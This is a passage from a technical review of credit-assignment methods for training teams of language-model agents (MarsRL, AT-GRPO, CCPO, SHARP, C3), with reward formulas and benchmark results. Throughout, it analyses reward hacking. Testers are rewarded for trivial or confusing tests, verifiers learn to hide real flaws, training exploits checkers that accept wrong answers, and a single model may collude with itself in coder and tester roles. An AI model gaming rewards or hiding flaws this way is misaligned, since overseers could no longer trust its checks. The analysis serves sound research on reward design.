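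Training only the Verifier and Corrector improved the Solver's first solutions more than training only the Solver did. Training two roles can affect the third because all three use the same weights. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to deeper reasoning. The Verifier and Corrector's outputs grew from about 5,000 tokens to 30,000, and the Solver's grew from 19,000 to 28,000 although training never used them. When only the Solver was trained, its outputs reached about 23,000 tokens. The model may therefore have learned to think for longer rather than to check its work. Liu and colleagues don't report whether the two versions were trained on the same amount of text.

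MarsRL also doesn't compare the team with a trained Solver given the same amount of compute. The team writes much more text per problem than the Solver alone, and the Solver might gain as much by making several attempts and taking a majority vote.

Liu and colleagues also paired the trained Verifier and Corrector with Solvers that had not been through MarsRL.

| Solver | AIME 2025: alone | AIME 2025: with trained checkers | BeyondAIME: alone | BeyondAIME: with trained checkers |
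|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-30B | 86.5 | 91.7 | 64.9 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.3 | 93.3 | 70.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 71.3 | 74.1 |

The improvements are consistent, but some may come from the Corrector solving the problems again rather than from checking. MarsRL's fully trained model scores 91.1% alone on AIME 2025, so the Corrector could have lifted the original Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek V3.1 to about that level this way. The results with Qwen3-235B are better evidence that checking transfers to other Solvers, because that pairing beat both Qwen3-235B alone and the MarsRL model alone on both test sets. The DeepSeek pairing also beat each model alone on BeyondAIME.

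### No run with a team reward

Liu and colleagues used role rewards in every training run they report. They varied the sampling and the roles trained, but did not train the same team on a team reward with everything else equal. Their results show that role rewards can turn an unhelpful checking loop into a useful one, but not that a team reward would have done worse.

The closest available test comes from Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MRC-MMAgent*, who trained one model to answer questions about images with the help of search tools. It plays a solver, an inspector that accepts or rejects the answer, and a second solver that continues after a rejection. All three roles receive one shared score:

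score = 0.7 × right final answer + 0.1 × valid format + 0.2 × correction

The correction term is 1 when the inspector accepts a right answer or when a rejection leads to a successful repair. It is 0.5 when the inspector rejects a wrong answer but the repair fails, and 0 for a false alarm. A harmless false alarm therefore scores 0.8 instead of 1. Without the correction term, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 62.3% on one test set and from 62.0% to 60.2% on another. A designer can discourage false alarms this way without separate rewards for each role. But this score gives the first solver as much credit for a wrong answer that is later repaired as for a right one. MarsRL's role rewards avoid this problem.

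Wang and colleagues also tried updating only the role they judged responsible for the outcome, such as the inspector after a false alarm. Training reward dropped substantially, and the model used its tools less. This is evidence against one way of dividing credit by role, but little evidence about MarsRL's, which computes a separate score for each role. The variant still used the shared score and only blocked some roles from learning from it. Wang and colleagues show the drop only as a curve, without numbers.

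### Right verdicts and useless reports

MarsRL's Verifier gets full reward for rejecting a wrong solution even if its report blames a correct step. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness when training a model to grade proofs. The grader could earn full reward for the right grade while inventing errors. The researchers trained a second model to check whether the reported errors existed and justified the grade, then multiplied the grader's reward by the second model's score. The average quality of the reports, as scored by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed equally accurate. Some of that rise may reflect what the second model tends to score highly. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) adds that a model can earn a reward for yes-or-no verdicts by guessing.

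The Verifier could instead earn its reward when the Corrector succeeds, but this has its own problems. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic to advise a frozen model that revised its answers. When the critic's reward depended only on the answers, the critic either left too many errors uncorrected or caused too many right answers to be changed, depending on the reward formula. Results were better when training rewarded right verdicts first, then added a reward for a right revised answer. On a set of maths problems, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 36.9% without a critic, 45.9% with a critic trained only on verdicts and 48.6% after both stages. Some of the last gain may come from the extra training in the second stage. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) uses the same order to train a critic of code for web pages.

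*ReCrit* (2026) scores the change from the first answer to the revised one. Correcting a wrong answer earns 1, keeping a right answer earns 0.6, leaving a wrong answer wrong earns −0.1, and making a right answer wrong earns −1. But MarsRL's Corrector gets the same reward for keeping a right answer as for correcting a wrong one.

Rewarding the Verifier only for its verdict can also put its reward in conflict with the team's success. Suppose a solution has a 40% chance of being right. Rejecting it is the right verdict 60% of the time, so the Verifier gets more reward on average by rejecting. But if the Corrector repairs only 10% of wrong solutions and spoils 30% of right ones, rejection lowers the team's chance of success from 40% to 34%. AT-GRPO, which trains a coder and a tester, combines team and role rewards so that each member's reward also depends on the team's result.

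The Corrector gets the same reward whether it repairs the faulty step or ignores the report and solves the problem again, so the reward doesn't specifically encourage it to use the report. Some independence is useful because reports can be wrong, and Huang and Yang's pipeline lets the model that revises the proof disagree with them. But if the Corrector always starts again, only the Verifier's verdict matters, not its explanation. Researchers could test whether the Corrector uses the explanations by replacing each report with a bare rejection and measuring whether the Corrector's answers get worse.

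### When the answer key misses a problem

An answer key for maths problems usually contains only the final answer, so MarsRL's reward would train the Verifier to accept a right answer reached through flawed reasoning. Huang and Yang tell their verifier to reject such answers.

Such solutions are common. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to examine right answers from three other models and found flawed reasoning behind 20–40% of them. In one training run scored only on final answers, the share stayed near 30% even as accuracy improved. The true figures may be somewhat lower, since many models used to find such flaws also flag trivial ones. But MarsRL penalises the Verifier for reporting even a real flaw if the final answer is right, so training can teach it not to report flaws it has detected.

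The check can also accept answers that are simply wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse training against a check that accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones. If p is the share of answers it accepts and q is the share of those that are wrong, then:

share of right answers = p · (1 − q)

Training pushes p up, but q can rise too. If p goes from 50% to 60% while q goes from 20% to 40%, the average reward rises but the share of right answers falls from 40% to 36%. Accepted errors influence training in proportion to how common they are, so they can make themselves more common. This depends partly on whether the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors.

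Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone is not generally enough to determine whether the check accepted wrong answers. Suppose every accepted answer is right in one case and some are wrong in another, but the check returns the same scores in both. The model then makes the same updates and leaves the same record, so telling the cases apart requires extra information about which answers are right.

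Moya and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small language model that had to replace a string of digits according to rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After GRPO training, the check accepted 99.4% of answers but only 2.2% were correct. They then audited accepted answers for full correctness and used the results to push training away from the errors, while trying not to slow the rise in acceptance. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

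In MarsRL, an error in the answer key would distort the rewards of all three roles. The Solver and Corrector would earn reward for a wrong answer that matches the key, and the Verifier would lose reward for marking that answer wrong. The Verifier could not be used to check the key, because it is trained to agree with it.

Checkers for maths answers usually err by rejecting right answers. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers but recognise only 86–93% of right ones on average. They often miss right answers because of an unexpected format or notation. In MarsRL, such an error would penalise the Solver for a right answer and reward the Verifier for calling it wrong. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to exploit may make it collapse.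 AIME answers are numerical, so their format is rarely in dispute. Code is riskier, because unit tests often accept faulty programs. Multiplying the number of tests in HumanEval by 80 lowered measured success rates by up to 28.9%.

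## AT-GRPO: a coder and a tester paid partly for the team and partly for their roles

*Stronger-MAS* introduced AT-GRPO in October 2025, a method that, unlike MarsRL, adds a team reward to each agent's role reward. In its coding team, a coder writes a program and a tester writes a test, which consists of an input and the output a correct program should give. The training software runs the program on the test's input. If the program's output differs from the one the tester gave, both agents see the mismatch and revise their own work, for up to four turns. Either agent may be wrong, so the coder is prompted to keep its program if it decides that the test is at fault.

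### Four candidates from the same point

By the coding team's second turn, four separate attempts would each have a different program and test in the prompt, so GRPO could not compare them fairly.

In AT-GRPO, each agent writes four candidates from the same point. The algorithm scores all four immediately, calculates their advantages relative to each other, and continues with the one that scored highest. The next agent then writes four candidates from there. Each comparison group therefore contains one agent's candidates at one turn, and "AT" stands for agent and turn.

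Continuing with the top scorer makes sense if a higher score now means a better chance of success later. *Stronger-MAS* assumes this and proves that the choice is optimal when the assumption holds. The assumption is doubtful for the tester, because a test's value depends partly on what the coder does after seeing it.

### What each agent earns

Each agent's reward is:

reward = α · team + role

The team reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The coder's role reward gives 80% of its weight to this pass rate, 10% to whether the program compiles and 10% to whether it runs without crashing. The tester's role reward is mainly how often a trusted solution passes the tester's tests, which measures whether their expected outputs are right.

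An appendix adds another term to the tester's reward, based on its mutation score, the share of deliberately altered programs that its tests catch. But the weights listed there add up to 1.8 instead of the 1 that the general formula requires, and the main text doesn't mention the term, so it is unclear whether the experiments used it.

The weight α was set to 1 in the experiments, "without further tuning". A sample configuration in *Training on Code Tasks*, part of the documentation for the project's PettingLLMs software, sets it to 0.7.

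### Results in coding, games and planning

*Stronger-MAS* tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on games, route planning, coding and maths. The table shows the percentage of coding problems solved with the larger model.

| Set-up | LiveCodeBench | APPS | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, untrained | 22.8 | 30.2 | 15.8 |
| Single model, GRPO | 25.7 | 37.0 | 12.1 |
| Team, untrained | 28.0 | 44.4 | 17.6 |
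| Team, ordinary GRPO | 24.2 | 40.2 | 10.3 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, shared weights | 30.3 | 45.8 | 18.1 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, separate weights | 33.1 | 46.5 | 18.1 |

Working as a team accounted for most of the improvement over a single untrained model, adding about 7 points on average before any training. AT-GRPO with separate weights added another 2.6 points. Ordinary GRPO made the team worse on all three sets, so the grouping matters a lot at this size. With the smaller model, ordinary GRPO improved the team slightly and AT-GRPO improved it more.

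The gains were much larger in some of the games. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the untrained 8-billion-parameter team solved 16% of levels. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 30% and AT-GRPO with separate weights to 98%. In maths, the same method raised the team's score on AIME 2024 from 36.6% to 57.0%.

None of the reported experiments varies α. The closest is a test of simpler rewards in the games and route planning. The team reward became 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the role reward depended only on whether an agent's output had a valid format. The success rate fell from 96% to 93% in Sokoban and from 93% to 89% in route planning, and stayed at 99.5% in Sudoku. The detailed rewards therefore added little on these tasks. There was no such test in coding, where it would have shown whether the tester's role reward helps.

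Another experiment used the smaller model to compare joint and separate training on route planning. One agent wrote programs to find a route, and the other checked the output and chose the moves. Agents trained separately and then combined solved 16% of the problems, while agents trained together solved 96%. Swapping the jointly trained models between the two roles cut this to 6%. The agents had learned different jobs, but the swap doesn't show whether the role rewards were responsible, because two agents with such different tasks might specialise under a team reward too.

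### When easy tests earn more

The reward formula can favour tests that are worse for the team. In an invented example that leaves out the mutation term, a tester can write either easy tests, whose expected outputs are always right, or harder tests, which expose more bugs but have wrong expected outputs 10% of the time. The harder tests still help the coder more overall, raising the final program's pass rate from 0.60 to 0.68.

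| Tests | Role reward | Team reward | Total, α = 0.7 | Total, α = 1 | Total, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 2.20 |
| Searching | 0.90 | 0.68 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 2.26 |

Searching tests cost the tester 0.10 in role reward and gain it 0.08α from the team reward, so they pay only if α is above 1.25. In general, an action that is better for the team earns more when:

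α > role reward lost / team reward gained

A mixed reward keeps the team reward's ranking of an agent's actions if α is above this ratio for every pair of actions that the two rewards rank differently. If the role reward is never higher for the action that is worse for the team, any positive α is enough. The sum then meets Wolpert and Tumer's condition.

As with the Thinker's bonus for detail, the ranking of two actions is easiest to reverse when they are nearly equal for the team. If searching tests raised the pass rate by only 0.01, α would have to exceed 10 to preserve the ranking, and the tester would again learn mostly from the noisy team score.

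The coder faces much less conflict because its role reward is nearly the same as the team's. With α at 1, crashing lowers a program's reward by 0.1, while any improvement in its pass rate raises the reward by 1.8 times that improvement. A program that crashes therefore gets a higher reward than one that runs cleanly if it passes at least six percentage points more of the trusted tests.

### Does the team reward reach the tester?

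AT-GRPO's published description suggests that the tester's team reward does not reflect what the coder does with each test, although the threshold of 1.25 assumes that it does. PettingLLMs' *AT-GRPO Algorithm* explains that the software calculates rewards after each agent's step, then copies the best candidate forward. When the tester writes four candidate tests, the current program is the same for all of them, so its pass rate is also the same and cancels when the algorithm subtracts their average reward.

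Waiting for the final program would not solve this, because only one of the four tests reaches the coder. If this reading is right, only the role reward differs between the tests, and easy tests have the advantage at any α. To give each test its own team reward, the software would have to let the coder respond to all four.

The weight α also makes little difference to the coder. If all four candidate programs compile and run, the team and role rewards rank them identically. A larger α then only widens the gaps between their rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels this effect.

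The formula gives testers an incentive to write easy tests, but *Stronger-MAS* doesn't report that testers responded to it, or how hard the trained tester's tests were. Its one coding example shows three tests for a problem about greatest common divisors. The two failed tests lack an expected output or use the wrong format, and the successful one has the right format and the right answer, 77. All three use the same five numbers as input, so the example shows better formatting but not better bug-finding. The project's documentation advises developers to reward coverage of unusual cases and "Penalize trivial tests".

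### Evidence from other testers

Other studies have tested what happens when a tester's reward depends only on validity. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, trained a coder and a tester as separate models with opposing rewards. The tester's reward is:

reward = v · validity + (1 − v) · difficulty

Validity is the share of tests that run, don't repeat each other and have the right expected output. Difficulty rises as the coder's program fails more of the tests. With v at 1, only validity counted, and the tester began writing trivial tests. The coder passed them easily, so it earned high rewards but learned little. With v at 0, training was unstable, and a score combining the tests' accuracy and mutation score reached 3.94, compared with 7.14 when v was 0.5.

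CURE, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, developed, measures the same weakness more directly. One model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem, and trusted tests show which programs are right. The tester's reward is based on how well its tests would help someone choose the program that passes the most of them:

value = p · (1 − a) − (1 − p) · b

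Here p is the share of tests that are valid, a is the chance that a wrong program passes a valid test, and b is the chance that it passes an invalid one. If easy tests are always valid but wrong programs pass 80% of them, the value of these tests is 0.20. If thorough tests are valid 90% of the time, and wrong programs pass 40% of the valid ones and 10% of the invalid ones, the value of these tests is 0.53, which is higher even though fewer of them are valid.

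In training, CURE estimates this value for each test. A test that every correct program passes gets one point for each incorrect program it rejects, so a test that every program passes gets zero. A test that rejects a correct program loses one point for each incorrect program that passes it.

Wang and colleagues compared CURE's reward with a simpler one that only checked whether all the correct programs passed, which is close to the role reward of AT-GRPO's tester. Wrong programs passed 42.2% of valid tests and 14.7% of invalid ones under the simpler reward, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under CURE's. Rewarding only validity does seem to produce weaker tests, although the difference here is moderate.

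*Stronger-MAS* reports that AT-GRPO outscored CURE with the same 7-billion-parameter base model, by 34.2% to 25.9% on CodeContests and 35.3% to 31.2% on LiveCodeBench. The comparison is poor evidence about the rewards, because AT-GRPO's team could revise its program, while CURE's scores are for a single attempt. When CURE's model used its 16 tests to choose among 16 programs, it scored 34.1% on CodeContests and 42.7% on LiveCodeBench.

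The example above also assumes that tests that are better at exposing faults are more often wrong. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) found this in *ATGen* when they changed a tester's reward. When the tester was rewarded only for tests that both had the right expected output and broke a faulty program, 67.7% of its expected outputs were right and 47.5% of its inputs could expose the fault. When it earned separate rewards for a right output and for an input that exposed the fault, 62.6% of its inputs could expose the fault, but only 44.7% of its expected outputs were right.

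The share of tests that achieved both was about 30% in each case, so the harder inputs brought no overall benefit. Under AT-GRPO's formula, if the harder tests still raised the team's result by 0.08, α would have to exceed 2.9 for that gain to outweigh a drop in validity of that size.

### A tester that gains when the coder fails

Rewarding the tester for exposing bugs discourages easy tests, but it creates the opposite conflict, because the tester's reward falls as the coder improves.

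Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025) show this happening in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, UTRL, trains the tester and the coder in turn. The tester earns reward for valid tests and for the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one of them. The coder earns reward for passing the valid tests. After the first round of coder training, the share of programs that the tester caught fell from 0.626 to 0.375. More training for the tester raised it to 0.447, and a third round brought no notable improvement.

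Despite this role conflict, the coder improved. It solved 15.3% of 945 competition problems, almost as many as a coder trained on the trusted tests (15.9%). A coder trained on tests written by GPT-4o stayed below 12%. The tester's reward fell because the coder got better, so a plot of that reward would misleadingly look like a failure.

Code-A1 also improved its coder. With models of 1.5 billion parameters, the average score on three coding benchmarks rose from 51.2% to 57.0%, compared with 56.2% for training on human-written tests. At 7 billion parameters the two methods were within 0.4 points of each other. In one case, a program that had to list every distinct set of three numbers with a given sum sometimes listed the same set twice. The human-written tests missed the bug, but the trained tester caught it with inputs that repeated a number many times, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1.

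Code-A1's tester can read the program before it writes its tests. When Wang and colleagues removed this access, the coder's average fell from 57.0% to 55.0%. They argue that the access is safe only if the tester is a separate model, because a single model playing both roles could learn to write trivial tests that its own programs pass. This is plausible, but their single-model comparison hid the program from the tester, so they didn't test whether such collusion occurs.

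In all these methods, a trusted solution limits what the tester can gain from conflict with the coder. Without one, the tester could earn reward by writing wrong expected outputs. UTRL discards tests that the trusted solution fails, so the tester can't earn reward by rejecting a correct program. ATGen gives no reward for breaking a program unless the test's expected output is right. Code-A1 is more lenient, because it corrects a wrong expected output and still counts the test's difficulty, but the tester loses validity reward.

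The training set-up also limits the harm in UTRL and Code-A1. The coder finishes its program before the tests are run and doesn't revise it in response, so the tester can't make that program worse. AT-GRPO's tester has more influence because the coder sees its tests and may change the program.

Suppose AT-GRPO's tester earned reward whenever the final program failed. A clear test that led the coder to a bug might raise the final pass rate to 0.68 and earn the tester 0.32. A confusing test that left the pass rate at 0.60 would earn it 0.40, so training would favour confusing tests. None of these studies reports a tester misleading its coder, but their testers had no opportunity to do so within an attempt during training. A designer could avoid this incentive by scoring each test on the program that existed when the tester wrote it, so that the tester would earn reward for finding a bug even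 if the coder then fixed it.

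## CCPO and SHARP: credit by removing an agent

A role reward, such as one based on a test's validity, scores a member's output without measuring whether that output helped the team. The most direct way to measure this is to run the task again without the member. Li and colleagues do this in CCPO (counterfactual credit policy optimization), first released in March 2026. Their team has a Thinker and a Solver, as in the earlier worked example, and solves maths problems.

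### How CCPO scores the Thinker and the Solver

For each problem, the team makes four attempts and the Solver makes four more alone. The training program pairs them up:

Thinker's credit = team's score − Solver's score alone

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the credit is +1 when only the team is right, −1 when only the lone Solver is right, and 0 otherwise. The program rescales the credit using running averages, compresses it to between −1 and 1, and compares it with the average for the same problem, as GRPO does.

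The Solver can't be scored this way, because a team without it gives no answer. The comparison score would always be 0, and the Solver's credit would simply be the team reward. CCPO gives it a blend instead:

Solver's score = g · team's score + (1 − g) · Solver's score alone

Both scores are standardised. The weight g rises with the Thinker's average past credit, so the Solver learns more from joint work when the Thinker has been helpful. With the published settings, g stays close to 0.5. If the two scores vary independently, g is about 0.54 when the Thinker raises the success rate from 60% to 70%, and about 0.46 when it lowers the rate from 70% to 60%.

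### What the solo attempts add

Subtracting the solo score doesn't change the Thinker's average update, as the earlier worked example showed, and in CCPO it doesn't reduce the noise either. All four plans respond to the same problem, so the Solver's chance of solving it alone is the same for each. That chance cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average, so the solo scores contribute only random variation between attempts.

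Suppose all four team attempts succeed, but only two of the four solo attempts do. Under a team reward, every advantage is zero. Under CCPO, the two plans paired with a solo failure get +1 and the other two get −1, although all four led to the right answer. Such errors cancel out over many problems, but they make each update noisier. Averaging the four solo scores before subtracting would remove this noise, but it would also give the Thinker the same advantages as the team reward.

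Therefore, if CCPO does better than a team reward, the Solver's blended score or a change in how much each problem counts is a more likely reason than better information about the plans.

### CCPO against the team reward

Li and colleagues compared CCPO with ReMA's version of a team reward. The table shows accuracy under GRPO, with the team reward before the arrow and CCPO after it.

| Model | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | Minerva Math | AIME25 |
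|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 → 61.0 | 20.0 → 35.0 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 13.6 → 14.7 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 → 53.4 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 16.5 → 20.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 → 77.6 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 24.6 → 26.1 | 13.3 → 10.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 → 79.4 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 | 13.3 → 6.7 |

CCPO wins for all four models on MATH500 and Minerva Math, but the other results are mixed. Its lead on MATH500 is 1.0 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 problems out of 500, and each figure comes from a single training run. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the 12.5-point loss with Qwen2.5-7B is a difference of five problems.

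CCPO also did worse under GSPO, a relative of GRPO that limits how much the probability of a whole response can change, instead of limiting each token separately. On MATH500, the team reward beat CCPO 87.0% to 84.4% with OLMo 3 7B, and led by 0.2 points with a mixed pair of models. CCPO won 59.2% to 57.8% with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The comparisons don't equalise computing power, and CCPO needs more of it for the extra solo attempts.

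Li and colleagues also removed the Thinker after CCPO training. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 4.6 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B, 1.4 with Llama and 1.6 with Qwen2.5-7B, so the Thinkers were contributing. But Li and colleagues don't report the same test for teams trained on the team reward, so we can't tell whether CCPO made the Thinker any less idle. With Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, the CCPO-trained Solver working alone scored slightly higher than the whole team trained on the team reward, so CCPO's lead with those two models could come entirely from a better Solver.

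### The Shapley value for three agents

In a larger team, a member's contribution depends on who else is present. Suppose a Writer answers questions with help from two researchers, A and B, who find the same facts. The Writer succeeds 30% of the time alone and 80% of the time with either researcher or both. The researchers produce no answer without the Writer.

A member's Shapley value is the average change it makes on joining the group, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time. Three members can join in six orders. Researcher A makes a difference in only one, where it joins after the Writer and before B. It raises the success rate by 0.5 in that order, so its value is 0.5/6, or about 0.08. The Writer adds 0.3 in the two orders where it joins first and 0.8 in the other four.

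| Member | Credit by removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Researcher A | 0 | 0.08 |
| Researcher B | 0 | 0.08 |

Removing one agent at a time gives each researcher zero credit because the other covers for it, although the team would score 50 points less without either of them. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) similarly proves that removal can undervalue duplicate attempts at a problem, while the Shapley value divides their joint worth equally.

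Shapley values always add up to the team's result, here 0.80, but removal credits often don't. If the team had only one researcher, removal would give the Writer 0.8 and the researcher 0.5, a total of 1.3.

In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose training teams on Shapley values. They argue that this discourages duplication because copying a colleague earns almost nothing. That argument fits credit by removal better than it fits the Shapley value. A lone researcher in this example would have a Shapley value of 0.25, and duplication reduces each researcher's credit to a third of that, not to zero.

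The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. An exact calculation needs a result for every subset of the team: 8 subsets for three members and 1,024 for ten. Yang and colleagues suggest sampling some of the joining orders and reusing each transcript up to the removed member's first message. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

The calculation takes much less compute when members work separately and the team's answer is a combined list of their claims. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley credit for such tasks. The program scores a smaller team by leaving out the missing members' lists, without running any model again. If the score is the share of true findings that the team reports, two members who report the same finding each get half the credit for it.

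Even an exact division of credit can't correct a badly chosen score. If the score doesn't penalize false claims, a member gains on average by adding any claim that has some chance of being true. He et al. show that under F1, which does penalize them, a member gains on average only if the claim's probability of being true is more than half the team's current F1.

### SHARP: removing one worker at a time

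*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduced SHARP in February 2026. A planner divides a question into subtasks, and workers carry them out by searching the web or running code. One model plays every role. Each member's reward has three parts:

reward = 0.9 · team result + 0.9 · credit + 0.1 · valid tool calls

To calculate a worker's credit, the program hides the worker's reply, scores the answer the team gives without it, and subtracts that score from the original score. In one example, the question was what percentage of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. The planner gave the correct answer, 92%, when it had a worker's search results but answered 85% without them, so the worker's credit was +1. The planner's credit is a constant λ times the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero.

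SHARP's name refers to the Shapley value, but the method removes each worker only from the full team, so it would give both researchers in the earlier example zero credit. The advantage is that it needs only one extra run per worker. For a team of 20 workers, that means 20 extra runs, while an exact Shapley value requires evaluating more than a million subsets.

Removal can be more informative here than in CCPO. Workers receive different instructions in different attempts, so the team's chance of succeeding without a given worker's reply also varies, and GRPO's average doesn't remove that variation. But an idle worker still receives 0.9 whenever the team is right.

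The closest comparison for SHARP is MATPO, a planner-and-worker system trained on a team reward. With the same 8-billion-parameter base model, SHARP averaged 32.6% on four sets of questions and MATPO 30.8%. The gap was largest on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. SHARP scored 50.8% there and MATPO 47.0%, a difference of about eight questions out of 200. *Who Deserves the Reward?* also reports a 14% improvement over multi-agent systems, but that figure compares SHARP with the average of four systems, one of them untrained. SHARP's average score is about 6% higher than MATPO's.

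Planner credit and worker credit both seem to matter. On MuSiQue, the score was 50.8% with both, 47.6% with planner credit only, and 48.0% with worker credit only.

Calculating credit for every worker almost doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained team used fewer tokens, about 8,300 per question instead of 9,100. The masked runs can happen in parallel, so a larger team need not take proportionally longer to train, but it needs more computing power.

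### Presence or content?

Hiding a reply puts the planner in an unusual situation. In the example about 1931, the planner wrote in its reasoning that the reply was masked and that it would have to rely on what it already knew. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trace Is the State* that removing an agent therefore measures the value of its presence, while training needs the value of what it wrote. Their method, C3, compares a message with others the agent might have written instead.

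In the earlier worked example, the Solver succeeds 70% of the time alone, so removing the Thinker gives its short plans a credit of +0.1 and its detailed plans −0.3. If the Solver's prompt refers to a plan, and leaving that plan blank lowers its success rate to 30%, the credits become +0.5 and +0.1. Both rise by 0.4 because they are measured against the same blank message, so the short plans are still ahead by 0.4.

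This shift does no harm when the algorithm compares an agent's messages in the same situation, because subtracting their average removes it. It matters when someone compares different agents or points in a task, or when the sign of the credit counts. In this example, anyone looking for harmful plans would miss the detailed one. The shift can also distort SHARP's planner credit, which counts only positive worker credits, by turning a negative worker credit positive. More attempts don't help, because they only measure the shifted value more precisely.

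Chen and colleagues measured the shift at 150 points in a three-agent maths team by replacing one agent's message with an empty one. They looked separately at 52 points where the message strongly influenced the final answer and different messages led to different scores. The average shift was only +0.02, but the middle half of the shifts ranged from −0.08 to +0.19, and the average absolute shift was 0.20. Some of this variation is sampling error, since each average with the agent present came from 16 runs, which gives a typical error of about 0.12 when the chance of success is 50%. A fixed placeholder message gave much the same results as an empty one, so the exact form of the replacement doesn't seem to matter much.

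### Redundant, harmful and backup members

Removing agents is a good way to find those a team can do without. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Skip*, used it to reduce token use in teams with a planner, two executors, a verifier and a summariser. They ran tasks with and without individual members, then trained a small program to predict when skipping one was safe. With Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems, skipping the verifier in selected cases saved 25.1% of tokens and raised accuracy from 65.2% to 66.4%, as the verifier had sometimes made correct answers wrong. Xu and colleagues also prove that ordinary records of the full team are generally not enough to determine whether a member was needed, so finding out requires running the task without that member.

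SHARP's credits also point to both kinds of problem. Training raised the share of worker calls with positive credit from 11.0% to 13.0% and lowered the share with negative credit from 5.5% to 4.4%. More than 80% of calls had no measurable effect, but not all of them were useless, because a worker also gets zero credit if it finds the right fact and the team fails for another reason.

Removing an agent can also leave an essential worker without credit. Suppose one worker identifies a film's director, and the planner then names the director in a question to another worker, asking where the director was born. If the masked run keeps that question, the name is still available, so hiding the first worker's reply doesn't lower the reward. *Who Deserves the Reward?* describes the masked run as preserving the other agents' interactions, so this could happen in SHARP.

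One of the "harmful" workers in *Who Deserves the Reward?* was arguably right. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that formal parties did not yet exist, so the planner answered that no party had held it. When the worker's reply was hidden, the planner answered Democratic-Republican, which matched the answer key, so the worker's credit was −1. Training on such cases teaches workers not to point out that a question rests on a mistake.

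Removal most clearly fails to measure the value of members who back each other up. If two researchers can each find the same fact, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit, and someone using the credits to shrink the team could drop both. Xu and colleagues avoid this by relying only on removals they have actually run and never adding together the savings from separate ones. The team reward has the same problem in training. As long as researcher B always finds the fact, nothing researcher A writes changes the score, so neither the removal credit nor the team reward preserves A's skill.

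SHARP's planner credit can even discourage useful backups. Suppose a worker finds the necessary fact 80% of the time, and the planner can't answer without it. Sending two workers raises the team's success rate to 96%, if their failures are independent. But each worker gets positive credit only when it succeeds and the other fails, which happens 16% of the time. With λ at 1 and the tool term left out, the planner's average reward is 1.44 with one worker and about 1.01 with two. For any λ above 0.25, training would favour sending one worker, although the team would succeed less often.

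Exact Shapley values would give the backups credit, but they can also give more credit to the worse message. In the three-agent example, the full team carries only a third of the weight in a researcher's value, and the rest comes from smaller teams that never work on the real task. Suppose researcher A can write a long report or a short one. The full team succeeds 75% of the time with the long report and 80% with the short one. Without B, it would succeed 80% of the time with the long report and 50% with the short one. The long report then has the higher Shapley value, by about 0.03, even though the short one is better for the full team. The Shapley value therefore doesn't always meet Wolpert and Tumer's condition, but removing an agent does if the comparison run doesn't depend on what that agent wrote.

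## C3 and COSAC: credit by replacing one message

C3 and COSAC, both from 2026, compare the different messages an agent might write, rather than removing the agent. C3, short for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation, replaces the original message with another and lets the team finish the task again. COSAC estimates the result of such a replacement from attempts the team has already made. In Zhang's survey of team training, C3 was the only method that gave counterfactual credit to individual messages.

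### How C3 scores a message

Chen and colleagues trained a team in which a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor writes the answer. C3 records everything the team writes in an ordinary attempt. It then goes back to the point just before the plan and has the Reasoner write several plans from the same prompt. The Actor answers each plan one or more times, and a verifier scores every answer. The models' weights stay fixed until all the scores are in. Each plan then gets:

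credit = its average result − average result of the other plans

The table shows an invented example with four plans and two answers to each.

| Plan | Results | Average | Average of the other three | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| B | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

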